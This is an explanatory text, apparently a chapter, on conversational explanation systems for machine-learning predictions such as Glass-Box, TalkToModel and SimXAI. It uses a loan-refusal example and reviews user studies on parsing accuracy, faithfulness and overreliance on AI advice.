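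If Ines asks the same question about her savings, the search finds nothing, because the tree never tests savings. The program can list every counterfactual for a record on a tree, so an empty result means that no change in her savings would have helped. But when Glass-Box could not answer a question, it said "I cannot help you with this query." A user can't tell from that whether the device misunderstood the question or the feature made no difference. A better reply would state that the model does not use savings, which the program could check by looking through the tree's tests.

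To support the fairness question, Sokol and Flach marked by hand which features, and which combinations of them, the law protects. If changing one of these would reverse the outcome, Glass-Box reports unfair treatment. This detects a model that uses a protected feature directly, but it would miss a tree that tested something closely tied to age, such as the length of a credit history.

*Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) gives real cases from decision trees trained on the German Credit data. One applicant would have had a different outcome as a man. Another was refused a loan of £836 but would have been approved for £663 or less, or for an amount between £883 and £1,285. A third would have done better with no savings account than with a modest balance. A notice that gave "loan amount" as the reason would have led the second applicant to ask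 for less, when asking for slightly more would also have worked.

### What seventeen users thought of it

Sokol and Flach collected opinions from six people with a general background in AI at the 2018 conference and from eleven visitors to a local research festival. They approached only people who had shown interest in the device and were willing to talk about it afterwards. The conversations were informal, with a few prepared questions to keep them going.

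Most participants enjoyed asking questions aloud. Some found the synthetic speech slow, unnatural or clunky, and switched it off to read the replies. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the personalised ones gave them information the default one had not. The most common worry was that people could not argue with the device or convince it that a decision was wrong and that the explanation missed the complexity of their case. Some also disliked the fail-safe reply or the idea of talking to an AI.

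Feedback like this is good for finding faults. It showed that the voice was a weak point and raised an objection that a test of understanding would probably have missed. It can't establish that the explanations helped anyone understand the model, because nobody took a test and no comparison group received a fixed explanation. The participants had also chosen to try the device, and they were playing invented applicants with no loan at stake. In the 2018 paper, Sokol and Flach planned a questionnaire at the conference to compare their counterfactuals with the decision tree alone. The 2020 article reports only the informal conversations and leaves formal studies for later.

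A short demonstration also provides little evidence about everyday use. In *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues*, Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues (2024) followed 19 households for 19 months as they used a feature that lets people ask Amazon's Alexa why it did something. The feature often gave a single reply without context.

Some systems do let users correct them. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that EluciDebug, the email sorter with adjustable word weights, helped users understand the program better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Those users were sorting their own email, but a lender can't let applicants rewrite the rules for their own loans. An applicant with a good argument therefore needs a person who can reconsider the decision, which Colorado's new law requires where it is commercially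 reasonable.

### The cost of building a dialogue

Sokol and Flach found that building Glass-Box took significant effort, even with ready-made parts for speech and language. They began with Amazon's Alexa but moved to Google's kit because Alexa required them to process the data on an online server. They then had to annotate the data by hand, which must be repeated for each new dataset. For each feature, they wrote a description that would sound natural in a sentence and marked whether the feature was protected and, in the 2019 version, whether the applicant could act on it.

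Entering the applicant's details by voice was also difficult. At first the device asked for them one at a time, but users struggled even though there were only 13 attributes, most of them multiple-choice, so Sokol and Flach introduced the ten cards. In hindsight they recommend an ordinary web form, which leaves the user in control. Some of the spoken replies also turned into monologues, mostly because the device repeated all the user's conditions before answering. This shows the user that the device has registered the conditions correctly, but it makes the answer harder to follow by ear.

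The last difficulty, which was unrelated to the voice interface, was that users tended to apply an explanation for one applicant to others who seemed similar. Suppose Ines tells a friend that 24 months in a job is enough to get a loan. The friend uses 40 per cent of her card limits and has four recent inquiries, so the tree never tests her time in the job, and the lender refuses her. Sokol and Flach suggest that an explanation should include the range of cases it covers. For Ines, that range is applicants under 25 who use more than half of their card limits. Users can also test their guesses with "what if" questions, but only if they suspect that the rule might not apply to other applicants.

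Sokol and Flach conclude that a full system is worth building only if its makers intend to deploy it or the research is about the system itself. Otherwise they recommend Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the interface while the participant believes a machine is replying. The hidden person interprets each question, runs the real explanation method and passes on its answer, and may take only actions fixed in advance. Researchers can then test the explanations without building the language software, and poor speech recognition can't affect the results. They can also record the requests that the method failed to satisfy, which helps them decide what to build next.

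People are better than most software at guessing what a vague question means, so participants may do better with the hidden person than they would with the finished product. The fixed list of actions reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A good result therefore shows that the explanations are useful when the interface works, but the interface still needs a separate test.

### What repeated answers give away

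Every counterfactual from a tree contains at least one of the model's thresholds. For example, "had you been older than 25" shows that the tree tests age at 25. The three counterfactuals available to Ines contain all four thresholds in her lender's tree. Sokol and Flach's 2019 paper includes a single explanation with four conditions, each with its own number. Someone who collects enough explanations can rebuild the whole tree.

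In 2019, Sokol and Flach left open how many answers copying a model would take. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derived mathematical relationships between the number of counterfactuals collected and the error in the copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) showed that tree models can be reconstructed exactly from counterfactuals that give the smallest possible change.

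Sokol and Flach propose two remedies. The lender can limit the number of questions from users it does not trust, or it can make the numbers less precise by adding random noise or using phrases such as "slightly older".

A limit on questions does little harm to honest applicants, since Ines needed only two answers. It protects a large model much better than a small one, because five answers reveal little of a tree with hundreds of tests but all of the tree used for Ines's loan. But a limit on each person does not stop applicants from sharing their answers. It also most hinders people who discover what they want to know only after several answers, and they are the ones a dialogue is supposed to help.

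Blurring the numbers does more damage. Suppose Ines were 20, and so years away from passing the age test. If the lender added noise and told her that 22 months in the job would be enough, she might wait a year, apply again and get another refusal. "Somewhat longer in your job" would be true, and Sokol and Flach cite evidence that such phrases make users more satisfied, but it wouldn't tell her when to reapply. Wachter and colleagues also want counterfactuals to be treated as promises, which is impossible if the number is vague or wrong. A lender could instead round towards the safe side and tell her 30 months. She could rely on that figure, but she would wait six months longer than necessary.

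### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the assumption that lenders must keep their models secret to prevent gaming. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that if people can game a scoring system, its designers probably built it badly, because whatever raises a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. The applicant who would have done better with no savings account is an example. The fault lies in the model, and secrecy would only hide it. Her argument does not cover companies that simply want to protect a valuable product, and she concedes that this commercial interest is a major obstacle.

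Rudin argues mainly against explaining opaque models with a separate post-hoc method. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a simple version of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explainer that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which. It may also match the model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race mattered in the simple model, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data.

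She would therefore use models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists, scoring tables and small trees. Most people object that these are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as loan records. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Interpretable models turned out to perform just as well, and one of them won a prize. Similarly, a list of three rules matched COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, using only age, sex and the number of past offences. An algorithm found the list by minimising

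$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

so with $\lambda = 0.01$ it would add a rule only if doing so cut the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect simple models to work elsewhere. Limited data usually allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. A good simple model is still not guaranteed to exist, and it may be hard to find if it does.

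Short models also have fewer inputs to get wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. People can also see what a readable model ignores. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer with Ines's tree in front of them could see that it ignores why she changed jobs, and could weigh her reasons separately. That would partly address the festival visitors' complaint.

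Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would leave opaque models almost no role in these decisions. As a weaker alternative, Rudin suggests requiring companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables like those lenders use. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and nearly match the accuracy of the original networks, but she admits they are harder to train. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot handle many real problems. It also reports the view that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had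 not met a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, though she allows that one may exist. She also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build.

A readable model can still be hard to understand. Sokol and Flach (2018) argue in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements* that a long chain of conditions from a large decision tree is not an explanation, because it does not show which conditions mattered. Sokol and Vogt (2023) add in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a transparent model may need further processing before its audience can learn anything useful from it.

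Even a short path can contain conditions that don't matter. If Ines were 30, she would land in leaf D after meeting three conditions: high card utilisation, less than 24 months in the job, and an age of 25 or over. The job condition is redundant, because with more time there she would land in leaf C, where the lender would still approve her. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured this redundancy on public datasets. With one widely used tree-building tool, about 60 per cent of the conditions on a path were unnecessary on average in the worst dataset. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, one path had 19 conditions, at least 10 of which a doctor could ignore. Few people could find the redundant conditions by eye, but their program did so in a fraction of a second for each case.

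## TalkToModel and its redesign

Glass-Box could explain only decision trees, and its makers had to annotate every new dataset by hand. TalkToModel is a chat program that works with any classifier trained on tabular data. Its 24 operations range from ranking the features behind a prediction to finding groups of people for whom the model is often wrong. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners struggle to pick an explanation method and interpret its results. With TalkToModel, they type a question and the program picks the method.

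### From a typed question to a reply

The paper's main example is a model that predicts diabetes from eight features, including age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI). A user asks how important BMI is for the predictions on people over 30. The language model T5 translates the question into a command in a small language that resembles SQL, the standard database query language. The command would read roughly "filter age greater than 30 and important bmi".

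The program then runs the operations in the command. "Filter" selects the patients over 30, and "important" computes where BMI ranks among the eight features for their predictions. The program puts the results into a prewritten template. The reply lists BMI as highly important, with an average rank of 2.86, where 1 is the most important.

The program writes the reply from a template, not with a language model, so it cannot contain an invented figure. The reply also repeats the filter, "age greater than 30", so the user can check how the program interpreted the question.

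Next, the user asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". Because "these people" refers to a group from earlier in the conversation, the command needs a context operator. One operator retrieves the last filter in the conversation, and another retrieves the last operation. If the last filter was a reference to an earlier one, the program follows the references back until it reaches an actual condition. Here it selects the over-30s again and returns glucose and the pedigree function, a score for family history of diabetes.

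### The grammar and its training data

The grammar defines which commands are valid. It lists the operations, the arguments each one accepts and how they combine. For a new dataset, the program adds the feature names and any category values. It can't list every possible number in advance, so it takes numbers from the user's sentence, including those spelled out as words.

T5 produces a command piece by piece. At each step, the program sets to zero the probability of any piece that would break the grammar, so every finished command is valid and will run. But a question outside the grammar also produces a valid command, so the user gets a well-formed answer to a question they didn't ask.

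T5 also needs example questions paired with commands. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with gaps for details such as a feature name or a number. The program fills the gaps from the new dataset, using at most two numbers per feature, and generates 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. This replaces most of the hand annotation that Glass-Box needed. But the pairs contain only 687 sentence patterns, and real users will phrase their questions in other ways.

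### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can rank the same person's features differently. TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, and uses the ranking that does best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random changes to a ranking's top features and measures how far the prediction moves. If those features matter most, the prediction should move a lot.

Let $f$ be the model's predicted probability and $x$ the person's record. The vector $m$ has a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the rest, and $\epsilon_n$ is a set of small random changes. With $N = 10{,}000$ repetitions, the average movement is

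$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m) \right|,$$

where $\odot$ means that each change is multiplied by the 0 or 1 for its feature. The program disturbs the top feature alone, then the top two, and so on up to half of all features, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Fudge}(f, x, m_k).$$

Here $m_k$ marks the top $k$ features in a ranking. With eight features, $K$ is 4.

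Suppose SHAP ranks glucose first and age second for a patient, while LIME reverses them but agrees on the rest. The scores then differ only at $k = 1$. If perturbing glucose moves the prediction by 0.04 and perturbing age moves it by 0.02, SHAP scores 0.02 higher. When two scores are within 0.01 of each other, the program uses the method whose ranking changes less when the person's record changes slightly.

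Slack and colleagues checked the selected explanations with a separate set of faithfulness measures. On the diabetes data, disturbing the top half of the features in these explanations moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and 0.072 for the best version of LIME. Across three datasets, the selected explanations did better in five of six comparisons and tied with LIME in the sixth. But they were selected using a similar test, which also disturbs features and records how far the prediction moves, so they should be expected to do well on these measures.

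Small changes also miss effects that only appear with larger changes. In the decision tree that refused Ines, an applicant needs 24 months in the job, and she has 10. A small change to 10 almost never reaches 24, so her time in the job would seem to have no effect in the test, although 24 months would have got her the loan.

### Asking about an unlisted feature

TalkToModel's "important" operation answers the question that Ines's denial notice left open. It takes the name of one feature and returns its rank, whether or not the feature appears in a list of top factors. Suppose that Ines's first lender, the one with the additive model, offered TalkToModel, and that TalkToModel's importance scores matched the contributions in that model.

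| What Ines asks | Operations | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| What were the top four features? | Top k | Card utilisation, missed payment, income, short credit history |
| How important was my time in the job? | Important | Sixth of eight |
| How important were my savings? | Important | Eighth of eight |
| What if I had an average time in the job? | Change, predict | Approval |
| What if I had average savings? | Change, predict | Still a refusal |

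The top four differ from the four on her notice because the program ranks features by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt her. Her income, for example, helped her but ranks third.

A rank only partly answers her question, because it doesn't show which features were decisive. Every feature gets a rank, even one the model doesn't use, so she can't tell from eighth place that her savings had no effect. To find out whether a feature was decisive, she has to ask a "what if" question, so she still needs to know which question to ask.

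### How often the parser gets the question right

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and recorded the correct command for each. They then paid crowd workers to rephrase the questions and discarded poor versions, which left between 146 and 201 per dataset. The parser's command counted as correct only if it matched the recorded one exactly. The table shows the results for the largest version of T5, which did best overall.

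| Dataset | All questions | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Between 23 and 37 per cent of all commands were wrong, depending on the dataset, and between 49 and 76 per cent were wrong on new combinations. The 24.1 per cent for COMPAS is imprecise because it is 7 questions out of 29. Exact matching is also strict, since a command that differs from the recorded one may still return the right answer.

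Training mattered more than size. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, got 40 to 44 per cent right with ten examples in its prompt and no further training. The smallest T5, about a hundredth the size of GPT-J, got 51 to 67 per cent right after training on the generated pairs.

### The comparison with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool that shows similar information in tabs and charts. They recruited 13 machine-learning practitioners and 45 health workers, 43 of whom had no training in machine learning. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with each tool, in random order. One option was that they could not determine the answer.

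| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | ML practitioners, dashboard | ML practitioners, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Health workers got about half of all questions right with the dashboard and about four in five with TalkToModel. The median time per question was 158.8 seconds with the dashboard and 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel.

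Two questions about the top features for an individual prediction caused almost half of the dashboard mistakes. To answer them in the dashboard, a user had to open the right tab, switch from the overall explanation to the one for a single patient, and rank the features, while in TalkToModel they typed the question.

These results show that people can look things up faster and more accurately by typing than by clicking through tabs. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because each question had a single answer that one or two operations could return. One question was about "the feature importance ranking of the age feature" for a numbered patient, which is almost the wording of an operation, and a participant could paste it into the chat. Nobody had to use the model to make a decision, so the study, unlike the loan-approval experiment, could not measure overreliance.

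Preferences were less clear-cut than accuracy. Among the health workers, 73.3 per cent said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Only 53.8 per cent of the practitioners said the same, although they had correctly answered every question they attempted. One practitioner would rather look at the data and reach a conclusion than get an answer within seconds. The health workers' trust in TalkToModel rose as they used it, and Slack and colleagues warn that its ease of use could give people a false sense of trust.

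### One tool-calling model instead of a parser and templates

In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the explanation methods and data of a system like TalkToModel from its conversational layer, which interprets the question, picks the method and words the reply. SimXAI replaces only this layer, using a single language model that has eight billion parameters, can call functions and needs no extra training for the task.

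The developer gives the model a description of what each function does, what arguments it takes and what it returns. When the user asks something, the model selects a function if one is needed. If an argument is missing, such as the patient's number, the model searches the earlier conversation for it, and if that fails it prompts the user. The program then runs the function, and the model writes a reply based on the result.

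SimXAI handles follow-up questions better than TalkToModel's context operators. In one example, a user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. When SimXAI replaces the parser, the program sets glucose to 105 and predicts no diabetes. Both replies include the values used, so a careful user could catch the mistake.

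SimXAI comes with 11 functions based on the question bank by Liao and colleagues.

| Subject | Functions |
|---|---|
| One person's prediction | The prediction, why, why not, how to get another outcome, how to keep this one, what if |
| The model as a whole | Overall explanation, performance, description of the model |
| Data and output | Description of the data, meaning of the output |

None of the 11 functions takes the name of a feature as an argument, so none corresponds to TalkToModel's "important" operation. If Ines asked about her savings, the answer would depend on whether the "why" function returned a score for every feature or only for the top few. If only the top few, she would be no better off than with her notice, unless she thought to ask a "what if" question. Developers can add functions, but only after someone notices that one is missing.

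### Two studies with very different scores for TalkToModel

Nguyen and colleagues tested the conversational layer alone by replacing it with SimXAI and keeping TalkToModel's operations, data and explanation methods. Thirty members of the public used both versions in random order and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each.

| | Original TalkToModel | TalkToModel with SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
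| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Average length of chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

The 92.1 per cent figure excludes the 24 times participants gave up, so 84.1 per cent better measures how often people got what they needed. The gap between the systems is about 30 points on both measures. Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI.

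In its own study, the original TalkToModel scored 91.8 per cent with health workers, also excluding the questions they gave up on. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the drop to 59.0 per cent. Each of Slack and colleagues' questions could be understood on its own. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-ups that depend on the previous question, such as how the prediction would change if "it" were lower. TalkToModel got this kind of question wrong in the glucose example. Nguyen and colleagues also asked for basic facts about the dataset, such as the highest recorded value of a feature.

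The participants differed too. Health workers know what glucose and BMI are and what values are plausible, so they may have phrased their questions more precisely or noticed odd replies. Because the two studies differed in both questions and participants, we can't tell how much each affected the results. In both studies, the researchers who designed the questions had also built the system that performed better. A fairer test would try both versions on both sets of questions and include the dashboard, which the second study left out. TalkToModel's lead over the dashboard might shrink or disappear on questions that need several turns.

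### How to test a conversational layer

A user study measures the whole system, so it can't show which part failed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore test three properties of the conversational layer separately.

SimXAI's parsing was tested by whether the model picked the right function. It did so for 86 per cent of single questions, 88 per cent of questions in short conversations, and 92.5 and 96 per cent of questions in two sets of longer conversations. TalkToModel scored lower, at 63.5 to 76.8 per cent, but its test was stricter because the command also had to have the right arguments. SimXAI's three sets of conversations had only 26, 40 and 31 questions. A language model wrote the longer conversations, and five members of the research group rated their realism at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

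**Faithfulness to the tool's output** is whether the reply contains only what the function returned. SimXAI's replies were faithful in 93.6 per cent of cases on one set and 91.5 per cent on the other. TalkToModel's templates avoid unfaithful replies by design. The measure does not assess the explanation method, so a reply that accurately repeats a misleading SHAP score counts as faithful.

**Use of context** measures whether a reply to a follow-up question takes the earlier conversation into account. SimXAI's replies did so in 90.9 and 94.7 per cent of cases.

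An error rate of 6 to 9 per cent per reply adds up over a conversation. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten replies contains an unsupported claim is

$$1 - 0.936^{10} \approx 0.48 \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59.$$

Ten turns is a realistic length because participants in the user study took ten on average. Errors probably cluster around certain functions or topics, so fewer conversations would contain an error, but some would contain several. Users can't tell which replies are affected unless they see the function's output.

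Testing every conversation in advance is not possible either. With 11 functions and six turns, there are

$$11^6 = 1{,}771{,}561$$

possible sequences of functions. At ten seconds per conversation, running them all would take about 205 days, and that is with one wording per question and one patient. By comparison, a lender that lists exactly four of eight features can produce only 70 different lists. Developers can cut the work by testing pairs of functions, of which there are 121, but this would miss mistakes that depend on something said several turns earlier.

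Researchers would like another language model to check the replies. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model and a person judge the same replies, and the two agreed on faithfulness about 90 per cent of the time. But the person rated 91.5 to 93.6 per cent of replies as faithful, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed at least as often. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how many of the unfaithful replies the judge detects, which is what matters. The judge and SimXAI also use versions of the same Llama model, so they may make the same mistakes. Agreement on whether a question depended on earlier turns was only 76.6 per cent in one of the two sets.

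A simpler check works when the function returns a table of numbers. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value that a written explanation gives for each feature, and compares them with the SHAP table. It reports any mismatch so the language model can revise the text. The comparison itself follows fixed rules, but it can't catch a claim that goes beyond the numbers, such as a medical reason for why a feature matters.

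### Keeping the results away from the language model

Another option is to keep the function's output from the language model. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 20 functions in which the model only chooses the functions and writes a sentence about what it is going to do. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tests a version for heart disease, in which the program runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. The model can't misreport the numbers because it never receives them, and patient records stay on the hospital's own computers.

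The model also can't detect its own mistakes. Barbu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 343 turns and tested six language models on it. The models got both the function and its arguments right in 72.0 to 89.8 per cent of turns. When a user didn't specify a patient, some models silently picked patient 0 or patient 1. A doctor would then get an accurate explanation of the prediction for the wrong patient.

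Better models seem to have made parsing easier since TalkToModel. Krjutškov and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, without special training, produced exactly the correct call for 93 to 94 per cent of questions about a building's energy use, while GPT-5-mini did so for 74 to 79 per cent. They compare these results with TalkToModel's 76.8 per cent, but the questions and data were different.

The user studies of this system are small. Three energy specialists answered every question correctly with the chat and 93 per cent with a dashboard, a difference of one question out of 15. All three used the dashboard first, so they had more practice when they reached the chat.

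In the heart disease study, Barbu and colleagues excluded five of their ten participants, whose answers showed signs of dishonest AI use or of taking part only for the payment. The other five found the chat easier to use than the dashboard but trusted the two about equally. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important feature for patients in general. Participants in the TalkToModel study had also made many of their dashboard mistakes on this kind of question. When asked to describe the predictive model, one of Barbu's participants named the chat's language model, although a decision tree made the predictions. The researchers interviewed three people, all of whom wanted the chat and the dashboard combined in one tool.

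### Explainers that build their own plans

*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) gives the user more control over which tools run. When a user asks a question, ECHO proposes a sequence of tools and gives a reason for choosing them. The user can add, remove or reorder the tools before they run. ECHO also creates some of its tools from the code of the model it explains. For example, if a film recommender has a function for rating films, ECHO makes a rating tool from it. One of its standard tools writes short programs to search the dataset, so ECHO can answer some questions that nobody planned for.

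This flexibility makes the answers less predictable. Vanbrabant and colleagues found that running the same plan again did not always give a helpful or correct answer. In a test on heart disease, ECHO had access to the whole decision tree but missed that a blood pressure of 110 would reverse the prediction. It found the reversal only when the researchers asked about that value and it ran the model.

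They suggest that users can have the system try again until they are satisfied. Nguyen and colleagues object that a satisfying answer may be wrong and a correct one may seem implausible, especially when the model's own reasoning is flawed. This objection is strong because people who ask for an explanation usually can't check it themselves. Vanbrabant and colleagues have not yet tested ECHO with users.

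*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A user uploads a model and asks about it in a chat. A router compares the question with descriptions of four tools and picks the closest match. One tool shows which words the model gives weight to when it processes a given word, and another measures bias. If the user asks how the model handles the word "she" without supplying a sentence, the system makes one up. The answer then describes the model's behaviour on that sentence and may not hold for others. The paper is a demonstration and reports no evaluation.

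### A list of operations instead of features

Unlike a denial notice, which lists features, the dialogue system TalkToModel lets Ines ask about any feature in her record, but only in ways that its 24 operations allow.

The list is fairly complete by one standard. Slack and colleagues wrote commands for 30 of 31 questions from the question bank. They had left out social questions, such as what other people have done with the system's results. They wrote the commands by hand, so this shows that the grammar can express the questions, but not that the parser will translate them correctly. Some commands answer their questions only loosely. The command for "What is the system's overall logic?" returns importance scores and the interactions between features, and the one for whether the model uses a certain feature returns the feature's rank. Sipos and colleagues also found that the question bank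 itself is incomplete.

If Ines asked why the lender cares how long she has been in her job, no operation could answer her, because the lender's reasons for building the model are not in the model or the data. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could not answer such questions for the same reason.

How a system handles unsupported questions matters as much as how many questions it supports. TalkToModel's parser always produces some valid command, so it may answer a different question from the one the user asked. SimXAI can reply without calling a function, but then the answer comes from the language model's general knowledge and not from the lender's model. Barbu and colleagues included 25 unsupported requests in their benchmark, and the six models each handled between 16 and 23 of them correctly. In some of the failures, models responded to questions about a patient's treatment or prognosis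 by retrieving the patient's data and explanations.

Unlike a notice, which displays its features, a chat doesn't show users which operations exist. TalkToModel partly addresses this with an operation that describes what the system can do and a button that inserts a sample question from a category the user picks.

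## The loan-approval experiment with dashboards and chat

TalkToModel's users looked up facts faster than people with a dashboard, but none of them had to make a decision afterwards. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI that was wrong about three in every ten. The main risk when people use such advice is overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines chiefly as accepting an AI's output when it is incorrect. People who had explanations resisted wrong advice less often than people who had none, although designers hope explanations will help people notice it.

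### Ten loans, each decided twice

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and about three quarters had no background in machine learning. Each judged ten applicants from a public dataset with eleven features, including income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided on their own whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Both times, they also rated their confidence and named the three features that had influenced them most.

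The advice came from XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. He and colleagues picked the ten applicants so that the model was right about seven. It rejected two applicants who were creditworthy and approved one who wasn't, and it was highly confident in two of the three mistakes. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got about 60 per cent of the decisions right, so the model was better than the average participant but still needed checking.

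Everyone saw the advice, but the five groups differed in how they could ask about it:

- A control group of 61 people got no explanation.
- A group of 61 used a dashboard with tabs for the different explanation methods.
- A group of 62 used a scripted chat, in which they clicked on prepared questions.
- A group of 61 used an own-criteria chat, a scripted chat that kept returning to the three features the participant had named in the first decision.
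- A group of 61 used a chat run by the language model GPT-4, in which they could type any question.

The same five explanation methods lay behind all four interfaces.

| Method | What the participant saw | What the participant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | A chart of how one feature affects predictions in general | The feature |
| SHAP | A chart of how much each of the eleven features mattered for this applicant | Nothing |
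| MACE, a counterfactual method | The smallest change to the record that would reverse the prediction | Nothing |
| What-if tool | The prediction for an edited record | New values |
| Decision path | The series of tests that led to the prediction | Nothing |

The decision path was a post-hoc explanation, because a model that adds up many trees has no single path to show. Participants could also look up the score of any feature, since the SHAP chart covered all eleven. Ines had no such chart, and her denial notice named four of eight features.

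The dashboard counts as interactive too, because its what-if tool computes new answers from values the user enters. The experiment compares having no explanation with four ways of exploring several explanations. No group received only a static explanation, such as a printed SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether one would have had the same effect.

### Measuring reliance

He and colleagues measured reliance in several ways, which a made-up example can illustrate. A participant named Nadia gets six of the ten decisions right on her own.

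| AI's advice | Nadia's first answer | Number of applicants | What she does after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | Keeps all four answers |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Switches on two |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | Switches on one |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer |

| Measure | What it counts | Nadia's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answers that are right | 7 of 10 = 0.70 |
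| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 8 of 10 = 0.80 |
| Switching | Initial disagreements in which she adopted the AI's answer | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| Correct AI reliance | Cases where she was wrong and the AI right, and she switched | 2 of 3 = 0.67 |
| Correct self-reliance | Cases where she was right and the AI wrong, and she kept her answer | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria for over-reliance, and one is that people accept advice more often than the system is right. Nadia meets this criterion, since her agreement rate is 0.80 and the AI's accuracy is 0.70. But her agreement rate also counts the five applicants on whom she and the AI gave the same answer from the start. Correct self-reliance is a more precise test because it covers only the cases where she already had the right answer and the advice could lead her to change it.

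Its weakness is the small number of cases. The AI made three mistakes, so each participant had at most three chances to resist one, and typically about two. A single decision could move a person's score by half. Group averages are steadier, though scores varied widely within each group.

### Results for the five groups

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Own-criteria chat | Language-model chat |
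|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switching | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Correct AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Correct self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

When the advice was wrong, people without explanations kept a correct answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people with the dashboard and 11 per cent for people with the language-model chat. All four explanation groups scored significantly lower than the group without explanations, and the language-model group also scored significantly lower than the dashboard group. The language-model group did not differ significantly from the two scripted-chat groups, so the experiment does not establish that a language model does more harm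 than a script.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations also made people more willing to accept correct advice, which offset the losses, but only the scripted chat significantly increased correct AI reliance.

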